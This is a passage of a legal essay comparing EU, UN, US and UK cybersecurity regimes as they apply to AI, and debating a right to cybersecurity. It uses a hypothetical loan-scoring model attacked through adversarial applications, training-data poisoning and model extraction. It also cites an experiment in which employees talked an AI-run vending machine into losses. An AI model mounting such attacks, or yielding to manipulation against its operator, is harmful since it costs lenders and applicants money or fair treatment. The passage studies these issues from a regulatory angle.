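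On that reading, the loan scorer's regular retraining probably isn't a substantial modification if the provider assessed the risks of retraining at the start. Adding a language model that reads employers' letters would probably count as one, because strangers could then feed it text. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) predicts that authorities and notified bodies will use it to keep their interpretations consistent.

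### Reports within 24 hours

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market. The main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must report two kinds of event, whether or not anyone is injured.

A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Recital 68 excludes flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it leads, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems. The recital's example is an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to send out updates.

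According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within one month of the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer reports through one online platform, which passes the reports to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

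The 24-hour reporting period starts when a manufacturer "becomes aware". According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission's test is an initial assessment that reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform doesn't record that moment, the site adds, so companies need their own evidence of it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start the period. The two accounts are compatible if a complaint obliges the manufacturer to investigate promptly and the 24 hours start once it is reasonably certain.

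Manufacturers have to report new attacks on their products even after the support period has ended, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, although by then they no longer have to fix the flaw. They don't have to search their old products for past attacks.

The duty to report severe incidents also covers both accidents and attacks, which the AI Act treats separately. The early warning only has to state whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts, so an incident can be reportable even if there was no attacker. The scorer's provider wouldn't need to know who put false repayment records in its training data to decide whether to report.

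### What authorities can do

An authority that has sufficient reason to believe a product presents a "significant cybersecurity risk" must evaluate it. If the product doesn't comply, the authority orders the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it. A significant risk is one with a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact, including "considerable material or non-material loss or disruption". The lender's €1 million could be enough, but probably wouldn't be under Article 79 of the AI Act.

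Authorities must also run coordinated checks of whole product categories, in which inspectors may buy products under a false identity. A manufacturer that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Harm to people matters again when a product complies with the law but is still dangerous. Under Article 57, the authority can then act only if the product poses a significant cybersecurity risk and also a risk to health or safety, fundamental rights, the services of essential organisations such as energy companies, or another public interest. So if a manufacturer has met every requirement, the authority cannot intervene over purely commercial losses unless they are large enough to become a matter of public interest. This concession is reasonable because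 authorities could otherwise act against a compliant product when a single customer lost money.

For high-risk AI systems, the authorities that enforce the AI Act also enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Recital 69 of the Cyber Resilience Act, CSIRTs should pass reported vulnerabilities and incidents on to their market surveillance authorities. These authorities could therefore learn of weaknesses that the AI Act does not require anyone to report.

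### How one Act can satisfy the other

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets a high-risk AI system meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act through the product-security law. The system must fall under both Acts and satisfy three conditions:

- The product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I, on secure design.
- The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements in Part II, on handling vulnerabilities.
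- The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Kamara and Bassini summarise the last condition as passing a conformity assessment and having a declaration of conformity. But its wording also requires the declaration to show that the product reaches the level of protection set by Article 15. A provider that secures the software around the model but ignores the model itself therefore can't claim to comply with the AI Act.

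The European Commission's *Recital 77*, which reproduces the matching passage of the AI Act, supports the stricter reading. The assessment must consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to change the system's use, behaviour or performance, as well as data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. For the loan scorer, the combined assessment would cover the lender's losses from attack A and the refusals from attack B. The arrangement does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider must still show separately that the scorer works in a recession.

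The security check normally follows the AI Act's procedure, under which the provider of a credit scorer assesses its own system. Article 12(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act makes an exception for some "important" and "critical" products, so that a provider can't avoid a stricter security check because its product is also high-risk AI. The list of important products includes biometric readers but not credit-scoring software.

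### Why cloud services may fall outside

The law applies to products and to their "remote data processing solutions", which are remote functions that the product needs in order to work and that the manufacturer designs or has someone design under its responsibility. The Commission's guidance bases the boundary on where the software runs. Addleshaw Goddard explains that software a customer obtains and runs on its own side is a product, but a web application used only through a browser isn't, unless it supports the functions of another product.

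The Cyber Resilience Act covers the loan scorer if the provider installs it on the lender's servers, but probably not if the lender's staff enter applications on a website. If a program on the lender's computers sends each application to the provider's servers for scoring, the Act covers both the program and the scoring function on those servers, because the program is useless without that function.

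According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), however, the guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as staff databases and the pipelines it uses to build and release software. A pipeline for retraining the scorer looks similar, so it wouldn't count as part of the product, even though a saboteur would plant the records in attack B there. The provider would still have to consider poisoning in its risk assessment.

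Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act refers cloud services to the NIS 2 Directive, which regulates the security of organisations rather than products and generally covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. A small company that offers loan scoring only through a website might therefore fall outside both laws. It would still have to meet the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, which apply however the provider delivers the system. But it couldn't use Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act to prove compliance, and it wouldn't have to send that Act's 24-hour warning. This is a serious weakness in the Act as a template for AI regulation, since companies can offer the same AI model as an installed program or as a web service.

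### A flaw that harms no applicant

Suppose the lender runs the loan scorer on its own servers. In 2029 an intruder finds a flaw in the login page and uses it to read the model's settings, including the weight the model gives each item in an application. The flaw doesn't let the intruder change anything or see any applicant's data. All scores stay correct and nobody loses a loan.

On Monday morning the lender notices a strange login and calls the provider. By 3 p.m. the provider's engineers are reasonably certain that someone has exploited the flaw. The provider must send the early warning by 3 p.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Thursday. If the fix is ready the following Monday, the final report is due within 14 days of that date. The provider must also tell the lender and any other affected customers, who may be running the same login page.

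Under the AI Act, the same break-in does not require a serious-incident report, because none of the harms the Act lists has occurred. If the scorer fell short of Article 15, the provider must fix the flaw and tell the lender, but it probably doesn't have to warn the authorities about a read-only flaw that exposes no personal data. Yet the intruder now knows exactly what attack A requires and can sell that knowledge to fraudsters, so a report at this stage could prevent the loss.

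Small changes to the facts alter what each Act requires:

| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, as a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder reads the model's settings | Report within 24 hours | No report |
| A researcher finds the same flaw in good faith | No mandatory report | No report |
| Attack A: fraudsters shape their applications | Arguable, because they may not have caused a "security breach" | Only if the bad loans are serious harm to property |
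| Attack B: provider finds planted records before retraining | Probably a severe incident, because the records could corrupt an important function | No report |
| Attack B: honest applicants are refused loans | Probably a severe incident | Yes, if the refusals infringe rights duties |

The Cyber Resilience Act is better at catching attacks early, but its reports concern the flaw, the attacker and the fix. The law doesn't require the provider to work out which applicants lost loans in attack B, so an authority that wanted to help those applicants would also need the report required by the AI Act.

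The provider probably can't rely on the AI Act's relief for companies with equivalent reporting duties, since reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to different bodies and concern different events.

### Cars and medical devices

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars and medical devices covered by the EU's sectoral laws. The main security rules for cars come from UN Regulation 155, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted in 2020. The EU made it compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. A manufacturer needs a three-year certificate for its cybersecurity management system, and then approval for each vehicle type. To get them, it must identify the risks, test its defences and monitor vehicles on the road for attacks.

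Regulation 155 defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and harm "the organization or … an individual", so a company's losses count. Its list of threats includes falsified mileage and the theft of proprietary software, neither of which endangers a driver. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, to the approval authority. Authorities therefore don't have to wait for an accident to get information, though they get it much more slowly than they would through a 24-hour warning.

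Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 rather than redesign its electronics to comply with the rule. This is good evidence that authorities can enforce a security duty even when no one has been injured, and that complying can be expensive for older designs. The case doesn't show whether the rule has reduced car hacking.

In the United States, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Companies applying for approval must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, a list of software components and evidence that their processes give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are "cybersecure". They must also fix ordinary flaws through regular updates and critical ones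 as soon as possible.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the devices, can refuse an application that lacks this material, and has generally been prepared to do so since October 2023. The law has changed what companies must submit, but that change doesn't show how well the devices resist attack. Section 524B applies even if a manufacturer shows that a hacked device would still treat patients correctly. Patient harm matters more after approval. Under the FDA's guidance on vulnerabilities in devices already in use, a flaw's seriousness depends mainly on the possible harm to patients, and the separate reporting rules focus on deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions.

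### Regimes written for AI

Outside the EU, three instruments written specifically for AI treat security very differently. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as "safe", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair". An organisation that uses the framework should therefore evaluate security even if it has already found the system safe and fair. The framework also lists security breaches and monetary loss as examples of harm to an organisation, so the lender's €1 million loss counts as harm.

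The framework separates security from other goals about as fully as possible, but it is voluntary. Organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate, and no authority checks the result. Under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the required level of security may differ from a manufacturer's own risk appetite, as Addleshaw Goddard reports.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) deals only with security. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of data and models, and include checking the supply chain, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. The code is voluntary, but it was the basis for the European standard ETSI EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports and prepare for incidents, but it creates no duty to notify a regulator. The code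 would be directly useful against attack B because it covers the sources of training data, which the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a component leaves out.

Colorado took almost the opposite approach in its 2024 law on high-risk AI. The law covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race or sex. Attack B would have mattered under that law if the district's residents mostly belonged to one ethnic group, but Attack A would not have.

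The Colorado law gave companies a reason to work on security without requiring it. A company accused of breaking the law had a defence if it had found the problem, for example through adversarial testing, corrected it, and otherwise followed the NIST framework or a comparable standard. The law also excluded cybersecurity tools from its high-risk category unless they were used in making important decisions.

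The Colorado law doesn't seem to have taken effect in its original form. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 appears to have replaced it with narrower rules on automated decisions. The new rules are due to apply from January 2027 and centre on consumer notices and human review. They would be no closer to a general security duty than the original law.

The three tests give these results for each regime:

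| Regime | Does the duty apply when no person is at risk? | Whose losses count? | What triggers a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Anyone's | An exploited flaw or severe security incident, with or without harm |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes | Individuals' and organisations' | Regular monitoring, at least once a year |
| US section 524B | Yes, for connected medical devices | Mainly patients', once the device is in use | No incident report under this section; other rules focus on harm to patients |
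| NIST framework | Yes, but voluntary | People's, organisations' and those of wider systems | No duty to tell an authority |
| UK code | Yes, but voluntary | Not limited to persons | No duty to tell an authority |
| Colorado's 2024 law | No | Consumers' who suffer discrimination | Discrimination, found or reasonably likely |

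## Should security be recognised as a right of persons?

A legislator could also make security one of the fundamental rights that other laws exist to protect. Security would still be tied to persons, as it is under a derivative objective, but inadequate security would itself infringe the right, so nobody would have to show harm to their privacy or equality. Individuals would hold the right and could presumably go to court over it, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers and leaves enforcement mainly to authorities.

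The AI Act might not need amending to cover a new right to security. It already protects Charter rights, so a new Charter right would automatically fall within the provider's risk assessment under Article 9 and the authorities' powers under Article 79. EU law contains no such right today, and the lawyers who want one disagree about how to create it.

### Security as practice and as a state

Vagelis Papakonstantinou, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argued for the right in a 2022 article. He distinguishes between cybersecurity as practice (the Greek "praxis") and as a state. According to the abstract that his research lab, CDSL, published in *New article on the need to introduce a new individual right*, the practice consists of the activities and measures needed to achieve security. The state results when those measures succeed, and in it persons need protection against any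 cyber threat.

Security for the loan scorer can mean a practice, which includes checking incoming repayment records, or a state, in which nobody has manipulated the scorer. A right to security would have to specify which of these it guarantees. Suppose the provider's checks cut the chance of poisoning to one in 200 a year, but a saboteur gets through anyway and the lender refuses 300 honest applicants. The provider has infringed the rights of those 300 people if they had a right to the state, but not if they had a right only to the practice and the checks were good enough. A provider that checks nothing and is never attacked infringes only a right to the practice.

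Data protection law suggests that a right to security should be a right to appropriate protective measures. *Towards a right to cybersecurity in EU law* (Chiara, 2024) cites a 2023 opinion by an Advocate General, one of the EU Court of Justice's legal advisers, who concluded that a breach of personal data doesn't by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. A right never to suffer a breach would require providers to resist every attack, which none could do.

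### The case for a new right

Papakonstantinou set out the practical case for a right to security in a policy brief for the European Liberal Forum (2022). He argues that EU cybersecurity laws address governments and large organisations, and that individuals are safe only if those organisations do their job. Breaking these laws leads to a fine at best. In the physical world, criminal law, self-defence and compensation claims support a person's right to security, but people have no equivalent legal tools online. Data protection law helps if an attack affects their personal data, and criminal law helps if it involves fraud, but he considers these solutions piecemeal.

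Chiara gives ransomware as an example of the gap. It can make someone's device unusable without affecting any personal data. The owner may lose money and suffer distress, but the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) covers a security breach only if it leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or something similar. Attack B might fall into the same gap if the saboteur invented the borrowers in the planted records, because no real person's data would have been altered. A refused applicant could still argue that the resulting score is inaccurate.

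Papakonstantinou and Chiara want somewhat different rights. Papakonstantinou rejects a social right, under which governments would promise a safe online environment, because it wouldn't give individuals any means of protecting themselves. He also rejects simply adding "including in the digital environment" to the Charter's right to security. He argues that people have had thousands of years to work out what physical violence is but only a few decades to do the same for digital threats, so he wants detailed legislation like the GDPR.

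Chiara prefers a broad right to a "secure digital life", with the details left to other laws. He models it on the EU's non-binding 2023 Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, and suggests that the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS 2 Directive could put it into effect. This suggestion is the weaker part of his argument because, as he acknowledges, neither NIS 2 nor the proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act gave individuals a remedy, which was Papakonstantinou's main complaint. Chiara hoped that new rules on liability for defective products would fill the gap, but a wrongly refused loan doesn't fit easily under such rules.

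They also disagree about whether the EU has the power to create the right. The EU treaties contain no article on cybersecurity, so the main cybersecurity laws rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the internal market. Papakonstantinou points out that the EU adopted its 1995 data protection directive on the same basis, years before the treaties recognised data protection as a right. He suggested adding a right to cybersecurity when the EU next amended the Cybersecurity Act.

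Chiara replies that Article 114 only supports laws that remove obstacles to trade, and that a law centred on individuals would stretch it too far. Amending the Charter wouldn't solve this, because the Charter can't extend the EU's powers. He therefore thinks a treaty amendment is necessary, like the one that gave the EU an explicit power over data protection. Papakonstantinou's route is faster but easier to challenge in court. The main revision of the Cybersecurity Act still rests on Article 114, according to Zeya's *The EU Cybersecurity Act 2*, a law firm's newsletter.

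### Why Article 6 of the Charter doesn't supply the right

Article 6 of the Charter already gives everyone "the right to liberty and security of person". According to *ECJ and data retention*, a commentary from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, lawyers had mostly read it as protecting only physical freedom. The commentary calls it remarkable that the Court of Justice, in an earlier ruling on storing communications data, mentioned a person's right to security as well as liberty.

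France's highest administrative court later asked the Court of Justice whether the right to security in Article 6 could justify making telecoms companies store everyone's connection data (eucrim, *Case C-512/18*). The Court answered in October 2020, in a group of cases known as *La Quadrature du Net* after a French digital rights organisation. It ruled that governments generally may not order such blanket storage to fight crime or protect national security (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, press release, 2020), though it treated serious threats to national security differently.

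Kamara and Bassini explain that the Court read Article 6 as corresponding to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people against arbitrary detention by a public authority. On this reading, Article 6 does not oblige the authorities to take specific measures to prevent or punish particular crimes. The Advocate General in the case had also distinguished a person's security against detention from the public security that a state provides.

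Article 6 therefore doesn't help the refused applicants in attack B. Nobody has detained them, and they can't use the article to demand that the state prevent sabotage. Chiara reaches the same conclusion from the Charter's official explanations, which give Article 6 the same scope as Article 5 of the Convention.

Thumfart (2022) argues that other human rights, above all privacy, still sometimes require states to guarantee cybersecurity. That argument would apply if an intruder read applicants' bank records, but it makes security a means of protecting privacy, and so again a derivative objective.

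### Germany's right to secure computer systems

In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a narrower right, to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. It did so when it struck down a power that the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had given its domestic intelligence service to search people's computers secretly over the internet.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's summary, *Provisions of the North Rhine-Westphalia Constitution Protection Act regarding remote searches* (2008), explains why existing rights weren't enough. The privacy of telecommunications covers messages in transit but not files stored on a computer after they arrive. The inviolability of the home depends on location, but a spy can break into a laptop anywhere. The right to control one's personal data was designed for separate acts of data collection, whereas an intruder in a computer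 may obtain a huge amount of data at once. The court filled the gap by drawing on the general right of personality, which protects people's ability to develop and live their private lives.

The right covers only systems that may hold so much varied personal data that access would reveal essential parts of someone's life. The state may secretly break into such a system only if there are factual indications of a specific danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as a person's life or the existence of the state. It generally needs a judge's permission, and the law must protect the most private material.

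The German right resembles a separate security objective in that an intrusion interferes with it before anyone shows which files the state read. The court treated breaking into the system as the critical step because it allows spying on everything else. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, by contrast, depends on harm.

However, the judgment would do little to protect applicants in the loan scorer example. The case concerned spying by the state, and it doesn't follow that a software company owes applicants the same protection. The court was also concerned with people's own devices, and applicants don't own or operate the scorer. Nor is the saboteur in attack B trying to learn anything about the applicants.

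### Does the AI Act move towards a right?

Kamara and Bassini ask whether the AI Act's treatment of cybersecurity moves towards a right to it, not whether there should be such a right. They distinguish cybersecurity's role as a regulatory target from its role as a tool, and a law could move towards a right by building on its role as a target.

They identify three roles for cybersecurity in the Act:

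- As a requirement, it applies to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk systems must also tell deployers what level of cybersecurity to expect and which foreseeable circumstances might affect it.
- As a criterion in the conformity assessment, it determines whether a system passes. The threshold depends on the system's intended use, its risks and the state of the art.
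- As a measure that authorities and assessment bodies must take themselves, it protects the systems they examine and helps companies trust them.

Kamara and Bassini consider the three roles connected, since leaving one out would create a gap in protection. They also stress that someone must make value judgements about which technical solutions best address the risks. For the loan scorer, the provider largely makes these judgements. It both decides what level of security is appropriate and checks whether it has reached that level, which is odd if applicants have a right to that security.

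Kamara and Bassini then compare Article 15, the Act's security duty, with the GDPR, which clearly rests on a fundamental right. Both laws, in wording that is similar in places, set out basic principles, require companies to build protection into the design, and tie the level of security to the risk. Article 15 goes further in one respect, because it also applies to systems that process no personal data. But the GDPR's duty to build in data protection applies to nearly all processing of personal data, whereas Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. They infer that the Act doesn't treat cybersecurity as a right, since a right would be difficult to reconcile with such a limited scope. They conclude that the Act uses the language of product safety and misses an opportunity to make cybersecurity a fundamental rights concern.

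Their conclusion is right, but the limited scope of the Act's security requirement is weak support for it. The Act's rules on detecting bias in training data also apply only to high-risk systems, but that doesn't mean equality isn't a fundamental right. A law can protect a right where the danger is greatest and leave the rest to other laws. The GDPR similarly requires a formal impact assessment only where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

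A law can establish an individual right without having a broad scope, and a broad scope alone isn't enough to establish one. The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more than high-risk systems, yet Kamara and Bassini themselves find that it doesn't establish an individual right.

A better test is whether an individual can enforce the duty. Article 15 gives applicants no claim against the provider. They can only complain to an authority, which decides what to do next. Chiara uses the same test when he notes that other EU cybersecurity laws create duties without giving individuals remedies.

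### What the right would change for attacks A and B

The right would add most in attack B, if its wording covered the scorer. Chiara's "secure digital life" might not cover it, because applicants never use the scorer. The Spanish government's 2021 charter of digital rights, which he cites, is clearer. It covers systems that people use, that process their data or that provide them with services, and the scorer processes every applicant's data. Chiara criticises the charter for focusing on information systems instead of individuals, but the charter covers the scorer because of that focus.

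Under wording like Spain's, a refused applicant could rely on the provider's poor checks without showing discrimination. This matters if the targeted district is ethnically mixed, because the refusals might then break no equality rule. If the right guarantees the practice, applicants could also object before anything goes wrong. If the scorer handles 10,000 applications a year, all 10,000 applicants could complain about missing checks, even though attack B would harm only 300. A legislator would probably want to reserve compensation for those 300.

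The refused applicants would first have to find out about the attack, but a refusal caused by poisoned data looks like any other. The GDPR deals with a similar problem by requiring organisations to inform people about breaches likely to put them at high risk. A right to cybersecurity would need a comparable duty, which supports Papakonstantinou's call for detailed legislation.

In attack A, the fraudsters take money from a lender, which would gain nothing from the right Chiara proposes because he argues that only individuals should hold it. Kamara and Bassini describe Papakonstantinou's state of security as a protected sphere for "natural and legal persons", which could include a company, although his policy brief argues only for individuals. Spain's wording covers systems that people use for their professional activity, so one of the lender's loan officers might have a right to a scorer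 that resists the fraudsters, even though the officer has lost nothing.

Italy's 2015 declaration of internet rights, which Chiara also cites, treats security on the web both as a public interest, which requires protecting infrastructure from attack, and as an interest of individuals. Attack B concerns the interest of individuals. The lender in attack A would have to rely on the public interest and explain why its €1 million in bad loans affects anyone else.

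## Which harms does a duty based on persons' rights leave out?

In attack A, the lender loses €1 million because fraudsters shaped their loan applications to fit the scorer. Rules that protect only persons' rights would do little to help the lender, as would most versions of a new right to security. A legislator could defend a separate security objective by pointing to the lender's loss, weaknesses that spread from one system to many users, attackers who change tactics, or the advantage of acting before anyone is hurt. Some of these reasons support a strong security duty but don't show that it has to be separate.

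### Losses with no identifiable victim

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude gave employees steep discounts when they asked and didn't recognise when they were exploiting its pricing. The machine had lost money by the end of the month. The manipulation threatened nobody's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the loss fell on the business that Claude was running.

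The sums were tiny, and the AI Act wouldn't treat a vending machine as high-risk. But the lender in attack A could lose more money in the same way, to people who manipulate the system it relies on.

Public bodies can lose in this way too. Suppose a city uses the same scorer for a loan fund for low-income households. The fund can lend €3 million a year, which is 600 loans of €5,000. If the fraudsters in attack A take 200 of them, 200 households that would have borrowed go without. Nobody can say which ones, and none of them had a right to a loan.

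The theft of a model is another loss that may harm no applicant. In model extraction, for example, an attacker observes a model's predictions and builds a near-equivalent copy. Article 15(5) of the adopted Act lists attacks on confidentiality, and Nolte and colleagues read it as also protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs. *The risk of unreliable standards* (Casarosa, 2024) therefore goes too far, as applied to the adopted text, when it argues that Article 15 looks only at the training stage and overlooks attacks on systems in use, such as extraction. Article 9 is the weaker point in the Act. A provider that assesses only risks to persons has little reason to spend money on preventing the theft of a loan-scoring model, because the theft does not cause anyone to be refused a loan.

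A defender of the present law can reply that these losses involve fundamental rights, since the EU Charter protects companies' property, including intellectual property, and their freedom to conduct a business. The Act's aims are also broad. Article 1, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to the Charter's rights "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". An attack that shuts down a power grid already has to be reported as a serious incident.

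This reply covers many of the harms, but rights read broadly enough to include the lender's bad loans would exclude very little, and the remaining exclusions would be odd. Public bodies generally owe fundamental rights to others and don't hold them, so the private lender would have a claim and the city's fund would not, even though the fund's loss leaves poorer households without loans. The rule on critical infrastructure doesn't help the city either, because the city's scorer keeps running while the fund loses money.

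The stolen model raises a further difficulty, because a fundamental right protects its holder against others, whereas the provider would be failing to protect its own property. If only the careless provider loses, it's hard to see why the law should intervene. There is a better reason for the law to intervene if the thief can use the copy to rehearse attack A against the lenders.

Reading rights more broadly also wouldn't change every part of the Act. The exemption for listed systems, set out in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, would still depend on harm to "natural persons", so harm to a company's property couldn't bring an exempted system back under the rules. A legislator who wants providers to count the lender's €1 million would do better to name loss and disruption explicitly, as the Cyber Resilience Act does.

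The argument from losses without a victim therefore succeeds, but it doesn't justify very strict duties. A lender that buys software can ask for a guarantee in the contract and refuse to buy without one. The 200 households had no part in the city's contract, so their case is stronger than the lender's.

### One weak model, many lenders

Suppose the provider sells the loan scorer to 20 lenders instead of one, and the pattern that gets a fraudulent application past one copy gets it past all of them. If fraudsters have a one in ten chance of finding the pattern each year, and each lender loses €1 million when they do, the lenders' combined expected loss is 0.1 × €20 million, or €2 million a year.

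The provider faces a much smaller loss. If customers would cancel contracts worth €1.5 million, its expected loss is 0.1 × €1.5 million, or €150,000 a year. A defence that stops the attack for €300,000 a year is well worth its price to the lenders as a group, but it would cost the provider more than it saves. Economists call the lenders' losses an externality because they fall on someone other than the person who decides.

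The market may not solve this, because a lender can't easily tell whether the defence works. If the provider raised its price by €15,000 per lender to pay for the defence, each lender would save an expected €100,000. But a competitor that skips the defence can offer a scorer that looks just as good for less money, and the careful provider loses sales.

The lenders also endanger one another. If the scorer runs on each lender's own servers, an intruder who breaks into the worst-protected lender and reads the model's settings learns how to fool the scorer at the other 19. Those lenders can't inspect that lender's security and may not know it uses the same scorer.

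Spill-over may be especially hard to foresee with AI. In *The Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Nexus*, Csernatoni and Mavrona (2022) describe AI as a general-purpose technology with many uses and spill-over effects, which policymakers struggle to predict. They expect far more vulnerable points than in earlier waves of digitalisation. They also criticised the EU for treating AI and cybersecurity as separate policy fields with different rationales, citing the drafts of the AI Act and the NIS 2 Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act has since connected the two fields for some products.

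The summary of the European Commission's 2021 *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the AI Act, listed risks to "safety and security" separately from risks to fundamental rights. "Security" there probably meant citizens' security more than protection against hacking. An annex to the assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, addressed the natural objection that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works". If so, a legal duty adds only paperwork.

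The Commission expected good companies to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements without being told to. It argued that the requirements belong in the law so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures".

The objection is weaker for security than for accuracy. A lender with an inaccurate scorer finds out as its loans go bad, and it can change supplier. A scorer with no defence against manipulation works well until somebody attacks it, so buyers get no warning. The Commission's answer is also too modest for security, because the provider in the example with 20 lenders isn't substandard. It calculates correctly and still decides against a defence that would save its customers far more than it costs.

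This is a good argument for a compulsory security duty, but it doesn't yet show that the duty must be separate from persons' rights. Attack B also spreads across lenders. If planted repayment records lead each of the 20 lenders to refuse 300 honest applicants, the provider must count 6,000 wrongful refusals, which an assessment based on persons' rights already includes.

The better reason for a separate objective is that a provider often can't tell in advance who a weakness will harm. The same poor check on incoming repayment records could let a saboteur make one district look risky, or let a fraudster make his accomplices look safe. A provider that has to classify its weaknesses by who they will harm will sometimes get it wrong, and fixing the check costs the same whoever the victim would be.

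### Attackers who respond to the defence

The AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. This works well for accidents, because events such as a recession don't become more likely when the provider prepares for them, but attackers react to the provider's preparations, which changes the probability of harm.

In the earlier example, the scorer's training data has a one in 20 chance each year of being poisoned through the outside supplier, and poisoning leads to 300 wrongful refusals. If the data can also be poisoned through the lender's own repayment records, with a chance of one in 100 a year, the expected number of wrongful refusals is about 300 × (0.05 + 0.01), or 18 a year. The provider then starts checking the supplier's records, which cuts the chance of poisoning through the supplier to one in 200. The calculated number of refusals falls to 300 × (0.005 + 0.01), or 4.5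 a year.

But a saboteur who finds the supplier's route closed may try the lender's records. If that raises the chance of sabotage there from one in 100 to one in 25, the expected refusals are 300 × (0.005 + 0.04), or 13.5 a year. The provider has then removed one-quarter of the risk, although it believes it has removed three-quarters.

The probability of an attack can also jump when somebody writes a tool that makes it easy. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares attacks on AI with deepfakes, the fake videos made with machine learning. The method behind deepfakes was complicated, but once an app had reduced it to a few clicks, people with no technical training used it widely. Comiter expected the same for attacks on AI, since researchers had already published software for designing them. A provider that set the chance of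 attack A at one in ten because few fraudsters understand machine learning would have to redo its estimate once such an app appeared.

Anthropic repeated its experiment with an AI-run vending machine using better models and more oversight, including another AI agent that acted as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. When the same system ran a machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. An estimate of losses based on the second office trial would have been badly wrong. However, the journalists were new users who had not learned from the first defences, so the case is better evidence that manipulation depends on the setting than that attackers adapt.

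Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable over time. They think this assumption might be workable for many conventional systems and aim their criticism at AI agents, which act with little human oversight. But a conventional system's risks are also unstable when people attack it. The loan scorer can stay the same for six months while the fraudsters get better at beating it.

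Banks and insurers might find this argument overstated, since they estimate the likelihood of fraud every year even though fraudsters adapt to them. An unstable probability makes an estimate less certain but still useful, and Article 9 already requires the provider to keep reviewing its risk assessment throughout the system's life. A duty based purely on persons' rights could also require providers to assume a competent attacker who knows their defences, instead of estimating how likely an attack is.

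Adaptive attackers mainly affect how a risk is calculated, which is a separate question from whose losses to include. They are a reason to doubt any provider that dismisses a weakness as unlikely to be exploited, especially since attacks designed around a particular defence tend to succeed more often than standard ones.

Still, attackers' adaptation gives some support to a separate objective. Fraudsters study the scorer because they can gain €1 million, which is the lender's loss. A provider that leaves this loss out of its assessment also leaves out the main reason skilled people will look for weaknesses. A fraudster who learns how the scorer handles repayment records can sell that knowledge to the saboteur in attack B, and honest applicants then suffer from a weakness that the provider had disregarded because the loss fell on the lender.

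Technical standards can also become outdated. Casarosa points out that the Act sets no timeline for revising the common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when no harmonised standard is available. A specification that lists the attacks known in 2027 would be a poor guide to those of 2032, whether it is meant to protect applicants or lenders.

### Enforcement before anyone is hurt

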